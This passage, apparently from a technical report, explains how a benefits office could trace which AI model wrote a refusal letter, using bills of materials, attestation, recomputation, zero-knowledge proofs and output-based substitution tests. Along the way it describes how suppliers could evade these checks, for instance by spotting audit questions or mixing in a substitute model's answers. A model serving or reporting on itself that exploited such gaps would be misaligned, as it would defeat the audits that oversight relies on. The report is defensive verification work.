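| Checker model | Supplier C | Snapshot of 3 February 2026 | Unknown |

Under "system data flow", the contractor might add the order in which these models handle a claim and when the fallback takes over.

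This is a good SBOM by current standards, and better than most offices are likely to have. It includes the small model inside the router, which an investigator might easily have forgotten. But it lists three drafting models, any of which could have written the letter. The office would have the same document for every claim it decided that week, so nothing in it is specific to this claimant's letter. Adding more fields wouldn't solve this, because the contractor made the list before the router received the claim.

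The aliases add to the uncertainty. If Supplier A pointed "drafter-large" at a new snapshot on 6 March, the contractor's own software didn't change, so nothing would have prompted its tools to generate a new SBOM. The list from 2 March would still be the latest on file four days later, when the office sent the refusal. Under CISA's guidance a new release should come with a new SBOM, but Supplier A would have to issue it and the contractor would have to incorporate it. It would be simpler for the contractor to request a dated snapshot instead of an alias. It would then have to change its own software to move to a newer model, and that change would prompt a new SBOM.

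### Hashes that a customer can't compute

The contractor wrote "unknown" in four rows of the hash column because it could not compute a hash without the model's weights, which suppliers of closed models keep on their own servers. CISA and the G7 working group both tell authors to mark the value as unknown in this case.

Supplier A could publish a hash for each snapshot, which it couldn't quietly reuse for different weights. If the supplier kept the weights, an independent expert could later compute their hash and check that they were the ones on the list. But the office would have no file of its own to compare with the published hash, and it still couldn't tell whether Supplier A's servers had used those weights on 10 March.

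*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposed that suppliers issue a certificate instead. It would tie a model's name to a versioned address in the supplier's API, much as a website's certificate ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. This could deal with aliases, as long as the supplier never changed the model behind a versioned address. The customer could check the certificate without seeing the weights, but would still have to trust the supplier about which weights were running.

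The same survey proposed a broader list for AI agents, with a required field showing whether the system prompt came from the developer, the operator or a numbered template. In the benefits case, the office would also need the prompt's text, or at least a hash of it, to discover that somebody had reworded the instructions on 9 March.

Hashes are much more useful for the reader model, because the office has its weights. If technicians replaced the original with a 4-bit copy in February, the hash would change even if they kept the file's name. Saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't necessarily mean different answers. A matching hash shows that the office has the right file on disk, and a developer's signature on the file can show who released it. Neither shows that the server had loaded that file when the claim arrived.

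### Adding dates and deployment records

An SBOM narrows the candidates further if the office also keeps deployment records, which show when each version of the system was in use. The SBOM's own date only shows when its author last changed the list. If the contractor finished a version on 2 March, put it into service on the 5th and returned to the old one on the 9th, the newest SBOM on 10 March would describe software that was no longer running.

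The contractor can link the SBOM to each deployment record by writing the SBOM's serial number and version number into the record. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends a unique serial number for every SBOM but doesn't require one.

Suppose that between January and June the system used two versions of the reader model and seven drafting snapshots: two behind "drafter-small", three behind "drafter-large" and two from Supplier B. If an investigator knows only that the letter dates from those six months, there are 14 possible combinations of reader version and drafting snapshot (2 × 7). The SBOM in force on 10 March lists one reader version and one Supplier B snapshot, but only aliases for Supplier A. This leaves six combinations, because the draft could have come from any of Supplier A's five snapshots or the one from Supplier B. If the contractor had also listed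 dated snapshots for Supplier A, three combinations would remain.

Narrowing the three possible models to one requires evidence about the individual claim. Suppose the office sent the letter before Supplier A's outage began. Supplier B then becomes less likely, but Supplier A might still have been overloaded or have refused the request. To choose between the small and large models, the office could restore the router from its backups, use the hash to check that it had the right version, and run it on the original fact sheet with the cost threshold that the contractor had set at the time. However, the office can't do this because it no longer has the fact sheet.

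Even so, three candidates may be few enough to trace the error. The SBOM and the deployment record identify a single version of the reader model, so the office knows which version to test on the claimant's payslip. If that version repeatedly enters 3,280 as her monthly pay, the reader is the likely source of the error, and it matters much less which drafting model turned the fact sheet into a letter. If it repeatedly gets the figure right, the error more likely came from the drafting stage, where the SBOM is least helpful.

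An auditor can learn more from the same records. If version 2.1 of the reader misreads yearly totals, the deployment dates show when the problem began and ended, and the office can review every claim from that period that included a payslip. The auditor doesn't need to know which drafting model handled each claim. But this works only if the office has kept its old SBOMs, including any that the contractor later corrected. CISA's guidance doesn't cover storage, so the office would need its own rule.

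*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) described a system for tying an SBOM to an individual output. The system computes one hash from the SBOM, the output, the user's script and the configuration, and stores it in an audit log. If somebody later altered the letter or the SBOM, the hash would no longer match, so the office could show which SBOM belonged to the claimant's letter. But since that SBOM lists three drafting models, the hash would tie the letter to all three unless the configuration also recorded the route.

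*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) presents software that detects which models a program loads as it runs and links the program's outputs to the SBOM. The researchers built it for secure facilities where scientists analyse sensitive data, and tested it with a model that predicts cancer outcomes. On the office's own servers, a tool like this could record that version 2.1 of the reader was in use when the payslip arrived. It couldn't do the same for the drafting models, because they load on the suppliers' machines.

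## Can cryptography tie an output to a model?

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that when a model runs on a supplier's machines, the customer can't tell whether the named model replied or a routing service secretly substituted a cheaper one. Cryptography can replace some of the trust in a supplier with evidence an outsider can check.

Much of this evidence depends on *digital signatures*. A signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. If Supplier A signs a note saying that its January snapshot wrote the refusal letter, the office can hold Supplier A to that claim, but the signature doesn't prove that the claim is true. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a receipt comes from the party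 whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### Signatures on files and documents

A model's developer can sign the model itself. Under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model-signing specification, software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list, so one signature covers both the weights and the settings files. The office then has to trust that the key belongs to the developer.

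That works for the reader model until the office's technicians compress it to 4 bits, because the developer's signature doesn't match the compressed copy. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for documenting such steps. The system that builds a file signs a statement of what went in and what came out, and at the higher levels the people who start the build can't access the signing key. in-toto provides a common format for these statements and lets an organisation specify which steps must happen and who may sign each one. With both, the office could show that its own build system made the 4-bit copy from the signed original. It would still have to trust the build system, and the evidence would cover only the stored file.

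Other signatures accompany the finished document. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record called a Content Credential to an image, video or PDF. The record contains a hash of the content and a list of what was done to it, such as "created with generative AI". The software's maker usually signs the record, so a reader has to trust that company's key and its account of what its software did.

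Credentials usually identify a tool or a company because their main purpose is to show the public where a file came from and whether AI made it. They can include a version number, but it may be the product's version rather than the model's, and the company that signs may not know which model snapshot its supplier used. In the benefits case, a credential on the letter might name the contractor's letter-writing program and the date, 10 March. This would be good evidence that nobody altered the PDF afterwards, but it would not rule out any of the candidate drafting models. If the caseworker pasted the text into a template, the new file would not carry the credential.

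### Hardware that signs what it loaded

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read or change. Engineers call this a *trusted execution environment*, and selling computing power on this basis is called confidential computing. The hardware can also produce an attestation of what it is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

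1. The customer sends a fresh random number.
2. The machine computes a hash of the software image it has loaded, called the *measurement*.
3. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that belongs to the running software. The chip's own signing key traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of software it has approved.
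5. The customer encrypts its requests to that public key, so only the attested software can read them.

The random number stops a supplier from reusing an old attestation, and the public key stops the supplier from passing the connection to a different machine.

These steps identify the software, but the weights are often loaded later from a separate file, so the attested software has to hash them too. It can then sign each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware signs the model and each input, then signs a hash that combines those signatures with the system prompt and the output. Changing any of these invalidates the final signature. This is the first method described so far that ties one letter to one set of weights.

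Such a receipt could even help with the fact sheet that the office deleted. The receipt would contain the sheet's hash, so the office could run the reader on the payslip again and hash each new sheet. A match would recover the deleted text exactly, and show whether it listed 3,280 as monthly pay. (If the designers had mixed a secret random value into the hash to stop outsiders from guessing the contents, the office would need that value as well.)

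The office would be trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of Supplier A. Song lists what it would have to trust, including the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing. Researchers who could tamper with the hardware have extracted secrets from several of these chips, and a supplier has physical access to its own servers. Somebody also has to decide which software to approve. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation leaves this decision to the application. A measurement is useful only if an auditor can rebuild the same software from source code and get the same hash.

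By November it's too late to send a random number to a machine that ran in March, so the office would need attestations saved in March. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that store attestations and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

Attestation takes little computation compared with the proofs described below, because the model still runs on a GPU (the kind of chip most models use) and only the protection around it changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw its dependence on particular hardware as its main drawback. Few people use it so far. According to Miller, suppliers built on protected hardware process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, though OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service.

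### Recomputing the answer

A verifier who holds the weights can rerun the computation without special hardware. Rounding makes an exact match difficult, so most methods test whether the differences are small enough to be rounding error.

In one approach, the supplier saves a short fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The verifier then runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. Checking is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. *TOPLOC*, a fingerprinting method from 2025, detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its developers' tests, with no false alarms. However, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small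 changes such as quantisation.

A more basic problem is that activation fingerprints show that a text matches a set of activations, but not that the model wrote the text. Even if Supplier B's model wrote the refusal letter, anyone with Supplier A's weights could feed the letter through Supplier A's model, save the activations and produce a perfect fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the random draws. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers. In the earlier example, the drafting model gave 1,640 a 97% chance and 3,280 a 3% chance. This corresponds to a lead of 3.48 in the scores (the natural logarithm of 97/3), which an unlucky draw can overcome:

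| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 | 3.48 | 0.20 | 3.68 |
| 3,280 | 0.00 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

A verifier who gets these totals knows that the named model wrote 3,280 and that it had a one-in-33 chance of doing so. Twenty replays without the seed couldn't establish that. If the verifier's total for 3,280 were only 0.90, the gap of 2.78 would be much too large to come from rounding, so the supplier must have used different weights, instructions, settings or seed.

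A single token is rarely enough, so Token-DiFR combines the gaps over many. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens, about a one-page letter, were enough to separate a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The supplier does no extra computing. Activation-DiFR, the same team's fingerprinting method, detected a 4-bit copy from only two tokens, but it doesn't check the draws.

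Exact recomputation may be more practical than it seemed in 2025. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-identical results from unmodified serving software by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the chips shared the work and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes during operation, and a supplier could record it each time the model runs. Other customers' text in the batch did not affect the results. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces several Nvidia GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. An investigator might not need the original type of chip.

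The one exception was some software for quantised models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so repeated runs differed. The office's 4-bit reader could have this problem, depending on which software runs it. Otherwise it suits recomputation well, though an exact check would need the batch size and seed from March.

Outputs from the drafting models are much harder to check. As Song notes, the customer of a closed model never holds the weights, full hidden context and seed that these checks require. Supplier A could run the check itself or let an independent inspector do so on its premises, but only while it still has the snapshot.

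### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier convince others that it did a computation correctly without showing them its secret inputs, which here are the weights. The details differ between systems, but the main steps are:

1. The supplier publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that works like a hash and prevents it from switching to different weights later.
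2. It rewrites the model to use whole numbers, so that every rounding has exactly one correct result. It replaces awkward functions with fixed tables of values.
3. It runs the request, records every intermediate number and commits to this record, called the *trace*.
4. It answers random challenges that test whether the trace follows the model's arithmetic. A hash of the supplier's own commitments generates the challenges, so the supplier can't pick easy ones and anyone can check the proof later.
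5. It mixes random values into its answers to hide the weights.

The fourth step works because checking arithmetic can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose the supplier claims that:

```
1  2     2  0      4  10
3  4  ×  1  5  =  10  21
```

The last number should be 20. The checker draws two random numbers, say 3 and 7. Multiplying the second grid by them gives 6 and 38, and multiplying the first grid by that result gives 82 and 170. Multiplying the claimed answer by 3 and 7 gives 82 and 177, so the claim is false. For grids with 5,000 rows and columns, redoing the full calculation takes 125 billion small multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. Current proof systems use a related but more elaborate method, called sumcheck, so that the checker doesn't need to see the grids.

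The resources needed to prove a model's output have fallen quickly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, handles a model with 400 billion weights on one GPU. This is much easier because the model uses only about 17 billion of those weights for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies from open models of about 32 billion weights, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

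Other systems save work by checking a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's work into chunks and proves only a few of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals a few random paths through the record of the computation, and compares this method with zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the full computation.

| System | Model | Coverage | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
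|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Full computation | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Full computation for a 1,024-token request | About 9 s per request, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Prompt and whole reply, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 chunks | 13.9 hours, mostly to produce the trace | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |
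| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | A few random paths | Under 10 ms after the model has run | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |

These times come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number version of the Qwen2.5 model. That much extra computation is too much for every chat message but perhaps acceptable for decisions about people's rent. At Sable's price, proofs for 100,000 claims a year would cost about $6,400 if each claim took 4,096 tokens. Companies are also starting to sell proofs. A startup called Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, though its product is still limited to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

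Anyone relying on a proof needs to check what it covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text, so a default proof wouldn't cover the whole letter. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks both the sampling and where the reply stopped, but someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the model's weights, so it suits an open model like the office's reader but not Supplier A's.

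The whole-number version also isn't quite the model that most suppliers serve. In Solberg's tests, its first-choice token matched that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B at 86% of positions. A proof about the whole-number version wouldn't apply to a letter that the ordinary model wrote, so a supplier would have to serve the whole-number version from the start.

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, is meant to avoid this by proving samples of the ordinary computation within a tolerance for rounding. It is designed for closed models, though its main test so far took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights. With its default settings, a supplier could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. The proof would catch a supplier who swaps the whole model to save money. But the wrong income figure is perhaps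 three or four tokens in a 300-token letter, so the proof can't show that the named model wrote it. *Seal, Then Sample* has a similar weakness. Checking five random chunks out of 163 has a 97% chance of finding a fault if half the chunks are bad, but only a 3% chance if one is.

All these systems also depend on correct code. Pogorelec reported that Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

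Even a perfect proof has limits as evidence of what happened on 10 March. Song points out that a proof shows that a supplier has a valid trace, not which machine did the work. The supplier could have produced the trace months later. Two versions of the reader might well write the same three-line fact sheet, and each could then have a valid proof. A valid proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the reader wrongly put 3,280 on the sheet as monthly pay, the proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that figure. That proof would be very useful to the claimant, who could show a court where the error began.

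### The router needs its own evidence

Even a flawless proof that Supplier A's small model wrote the letter from the fact sheet would begin with the request that reached Supplier A, after the router had chosen the model. The proof would be the same whether the router had followed its rules, someone had changed its cost threshold the day before, or a bug had sent every claim to the small model. It also wouldn't show whether the contractor's software had asked for several drafts and kept only this one.

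The contractor could run the router in protected hardware, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes for services that pass requests on to other companies' models. A useful receipt would include hashes of the fact sheet and of the router's prediction model, the charge for cost, both scores and the choice. An investigator could then see that the small model had scored 0.915 and the large one 0.905, and confirm that the router had applied its rules correctly. Attestation only proves which code ran, so it would not show whether those rules were sensible.

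The receipts also have to link to each other. If the hash of the reader's output matches the hash of the router's input, nobody changed the fact sheet in between. However, the contractor's software may legitimately change a request, for example by adding the office's standing instructions. *AEX* (2026) is a proposed extension to existing APIs that adds signed, linked records to requests and outputs, and distinguishes changes that the customer accepted from unauthorised ones. A protected gateway can do this without exposing claimants' details to the contractor's staff. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) planted markers in a prompt, a response and a supplier's password-like credential. All three were visible to the business side of an ordinary gateway, but none were visible to the business side of the protected one.

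A skipped step leaves no receipt, so the office has to decide in advance which receipts it requires. It could follow in-toto's approach and set its mailing software to hold any letter that lacks valid receipts from the reader, the router, one approved drafting model and the checker. With that rule in place, the letter would have stayed in the queue if the checker had never run on 10 March.

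## Can a model be identified from its outputs alone?

The cryptographic methods need the supplier's help or a copy of the weights. Most customers have only the answers. Cai and colleagues describe the customer's problem as a choice between two hypotheses. For any prompt x, a model gives each possible answer y some probability, and these probabilities together are its *distribution*. If P_spec is the distribution of the model that the supplier advertises, and P_actual that of whatever is running, the hypotheses are:

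```
H0 (honest supplier):  P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)  for every prompt x
H1 (substitution):     P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x)  for some prompt x
```

*Model substitution* means serving a different model from the one named, whether deliberately or by accident. A supplier might do it to save money or to handle heavy demand. The auditor sees only the answers, not the probabilities behind them, so a test can wrongly flag an honest supplier or miss a real substitution. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real substitution.

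### Simple checks that fail

Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to identify it. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually gave their family and developer, but direct questions about size or compression produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made a model give a false name.

Exam scores are little better at identifying a model. A compressed, 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original. A dishonest supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Researchers trained classifiers to tell compressed models' answers from the originals', but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

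### Comparing two sets of answers

A better approach is to collect one set of answers from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then checks whether answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They combined the counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

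```
MMD =   average matches within the trusted set
      + average matches within the API's set
      − 2 × average matches between the two sets
```

Suppose each side gives two answers, and each word is one token:

| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | we refuse your claim | we refuse this claim |
| API | your claim is refused | your claim was refused |

The trusted copy's answers match each other at three positions, and so do the API's. No answer from one set matches any from the other, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be around zero.

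To check whether a score of 6 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the four answers into new pairs and recalculates. There are only three ways to split them, and the other two both give −3. Chance alone would therefore produce a 6 one time in three, too often for the score to count as evidence. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 possible splits, and luck is a poor explanation for a score higher than nearly all the others.

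With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the endpoints differed detectably from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would.

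Cai and colleagues found that this test fails when a supplier mixes in answers from another model. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also how often it flags honest suppliers.

Formatting can also mislead a test that relies on outputs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one service dropped the space at the start of every answer, which shifted every later character by one position. The test flagged the service every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space.

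Their own test sends each question to the API only once. The questions are ordinary ones, so a supplier would struggle to spot the audit. The trusted copy answers each question 100 times, and every answer gets a score for how unusual its words are. To compute it, the auditor looks up where each token stood on the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that rank, and averages. The API's answer then gets a position r among the 100:

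```
r = (answers with a lower score + U × answers with an equal score) / 100
    where U is a random number between 0 and 1
```

If the API's answer scores higher than 93 of the others and ties with none, r is 0.93. For an honest supplier, every value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so roughly ten questions in 100 should give an r above 0.9. If 30 do, the API is choosing odd words too often. The full test sorts the n values of r and measures how far they are from an even spacing:

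```
ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) )²
```

This method was better than the MMD test at detecting most 4-bit copies, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models. It also needs the model's weights, so the benefits office could use it to check a company that hosts an open-weight model, but not to check Supplier A. According to Cai and colleagues, token probabilities from the supplier would allow a much stronger comparison, but that also requires a reference copy, and suppliers can withhold the probabilities.

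### Scoring how surprising each answer is

Both tests work best when the supplier uses the same settings as the auditor. Honest suppliers often use different settings, and a test that ignores this will wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating changes that affect all answers from those that affect a few.

Their method starts with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives a token. In the earlier example, the drafting model gave 1,640 a 97% chance, a surprisal of 0.03, and 3,280 a 3% chance, a surprisal of 3.51. The average that the model itself would expect at that point is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 3.51, or about 0.13. Adding up over the whole answer gives a score:

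```
z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation of the total
```

Suppose the standard deviation for a 300-token letter is 12. The wrong figure, 3,280, adds about 3.4 to the excess and raises z by less than 0.3, which is too little to make the letter look like another model's work. If a different model wrote the letter, and its tokens were on average 0.15 more surprising than expected, the excess would be 300 × 0.15 = 45 and z would be 45 / 12 = 3.75.

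A supplier that uses a higher temperature makes every answer more surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the answers' z scores add up to roughly zero, and recalculates the scores at that temperature. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model that handles a tenth of the requests should leave a cluster of such answers.

The researchers set the threshold by running the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For Qwen3.8-27B's longer answers, the threshold was five answers out of 200, so a sixth triggered an alarm.

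They tested two open-weight models at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, using 143,955 responses in total. They simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. These are the results for audits of 200 requests, with the main substitute for each model answering 10% of them:

| Claimed model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|
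| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When the researchers adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation, neither test caught any of the 10% substitutions tried on the short answers. The researchers classed endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings, so a few of the false alarms could have been real substitutions.

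API-TAIL misses some substitutions. When the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the test on long answers caught the version served by one outside company 69% of the time. It caught the version from the developer's own platform at most 7% of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests. A supplier could realistically leave an old snapshot running after announcing a new one, and this may be among the hardest substitutions to catch. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though the model may have been the one named.

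### How often an alarm is right

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose 5% of endpoints substitute models, and a test has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.069. Out of 10,000 endpoints:

| | Endpoints | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting | 500 | 345 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 656 |

Only 345 of the 1,001 alarms (about 34%) are correct, so an agency that cancelled a contract after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

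This example is pessimistic because it combines API-TAIL's power on Qwen's long answers with its false-alarm rate at the worst Gemma endpoint. When both figures come from the same model, an alarm would be right about 43% of the time for Gemma and 95% for Qwen. An agency can also repeat the audit with new questions. If the errors in the two audits were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance that the alarm is right from 34% to about 84%. But errors often aren't independent. An endpoint that serves the promised model but adds its own system prompt would probably fail both audits, so an agency should ask the supplier about its settings before accusing it.

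### Fingerprints

An auditor who finds that the wrong model is running will want to know which model it is. *FLIPS* (2026) defines *fingerprinting* as identifying a model from patterns already present in its answers. A watermark differs in that someone adds the pattern on purpose.

*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one, so it also works for closed models. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 commercial endpoints and wrongly rejected none of the 16 controls. However, 16 controls are too few to rule out a 10% false-alarm rate, because a test with that rate would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

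*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents an audit that estimates what share of requests a substitute model handles. The audit flagged 78% of complete swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. An office that left the effort setting blank might get an alarm when the supplier changed the default.

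Many fingerprints are designed to stay the same across versions of a model, but here the differences between versions matter. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests whether one model derives from another, which helps a developer who suspects that somebody has copied its work. Zhu and colleagues note that such fingerprints should survive further training. A fingerprint that is the same for Supplier A's January and March snapshots can't show which of them was running on 10 March.

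### One letter from March

The substitution tests also need many answers, usually ones the auditor requested specifically for the test. If the office sent Supplier A 200 requests in November, it would learn about the model running then. It could instead test 200 letters saved from March, but API-TAIL, for example, might show that about 20 of them came from another model without showing which 20, because a model that hasn't been substituted also produces a few odd answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such tests check whether answers fit a model's distribution, while their own method uses the seed to check a particular text.

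Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) also tested attribution from single texts in *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models who had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Naming the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, at 10.7%, but it named the right model for only one of the 1,792 texts by 2026 models. It usually chose an older model from the same company.

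For the refusal letter, this suggests that an expert might be able to tell Supplier A's work from Supplier B's, but probably not one of Supplier A's snapshots from another. Even the first is doubtful, because a benefit letter is short and formulaic. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how such conditions affect a classifier that has seen examples from every candidate:

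| Text | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families, unedited | 81% | 12.5% |
| The same, after another model paraphrased everything | 72% | 12.5% |
| The same, also without openings, endings, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
| Only 50 words of that last version | 22–27% | 12.5% |
| Texts that combine given sources | 39% | 12.5% |
| Rewrites of a given text | 36% | 12.5% |
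| Two models from the Llama family, unedited | 61–72% | 50% |

The same classifier reached 95% on arguments and advice, where a model has more freedom. Turning a fact sheet into a letter is more like combining sources than writing arguments or advice, and a caseworker may have edited the letter.

A classifier built in January might also do badly on a version of the same model released in March. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a copy of a language model to the style of each of five model families, then assigned each text to the family whose copy gave it the highest probability. On texts of 90 to 220 words, this method was right 99.7% of the time for familiar models and subjects. Accuracy fell to 84% for newer versions of the models, and to 74% when the type of text was also new.

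Developers often train a model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation, and this can also make the two sound alike. Ko and colleagues' method attributed most texts from six distilled models to their teachers. Similarly, the three strongest models in the study by Desai and colleagues attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. If Supplier B had trained its model on Supplier A's answers, the model's letters might look like Supplier A's. Examples from both models help a great deal. With them, Modarres and colleagues' classifier told distilled models from their teachers 75% to nearly 100% of the time.

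Attribution is easier for the office than for someone who finds an anonymous text, because its bill of materials and deployment records give it a short list of candidate models. If those models were still available, the office could have each write several hundred letters from invented fact sheets and train a classifier on them. Suppose the classifier correctly identified 80% of each supplier's letters, and Supplier B wrote 100 of the 1,000 letters on 10 March because of the outage. The classifier would assign 80 of those 100 letters to Supplier B, but it would also wrongly assign it 180 of Supplier A's 900. If the claimant's letter were assigned to Supplier B, the probability that Supplier B wrote it would rise from 10% to 31% (80 in 260), so Supplier A would still be the more likely source.

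### Marking the reasoning summary

A single text is much easier to attribute if the supplier has agreed to mark it. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the reasoning summary, a short account of their reasoning that some models return with an answer. This leaves the answer almost unchanged.

The auditor secretly assigns each model a list covering about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour them in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary:

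```
Z = (listed tokens found − number expected) / standard deviation
```

The expected number and standard deviation come from earlier summaries by the same model. The auditor calculates Z for each model's list, and the highest Z indicates which model wrote the summary. With four models to choose from, this method identified the correct one for 97% to nearly 100% of summaries. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught at least 87% of substitutions for every pair of models and type of task.

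The models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and the researchers gave lists only to models that differed in family or size. They didn't test giving each snapshot its own list, as Supplier A would need to do. Rewriting that replaced many of the words in the summaries reduced detection to 79% on average. In the worst case, a different model trained on marked summaries passed as the original 63% of the time.

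The mark also identifies only the model that wrote the summary. If the supplier produces summaries and answers separately, connecting the two requires further evidence, such as hardware attestation. Still, checking for the mark is one of the few output tests that could help with an old letter, if the supplier had joined the scheme by March and the office had kept the summary.

### Testing every day

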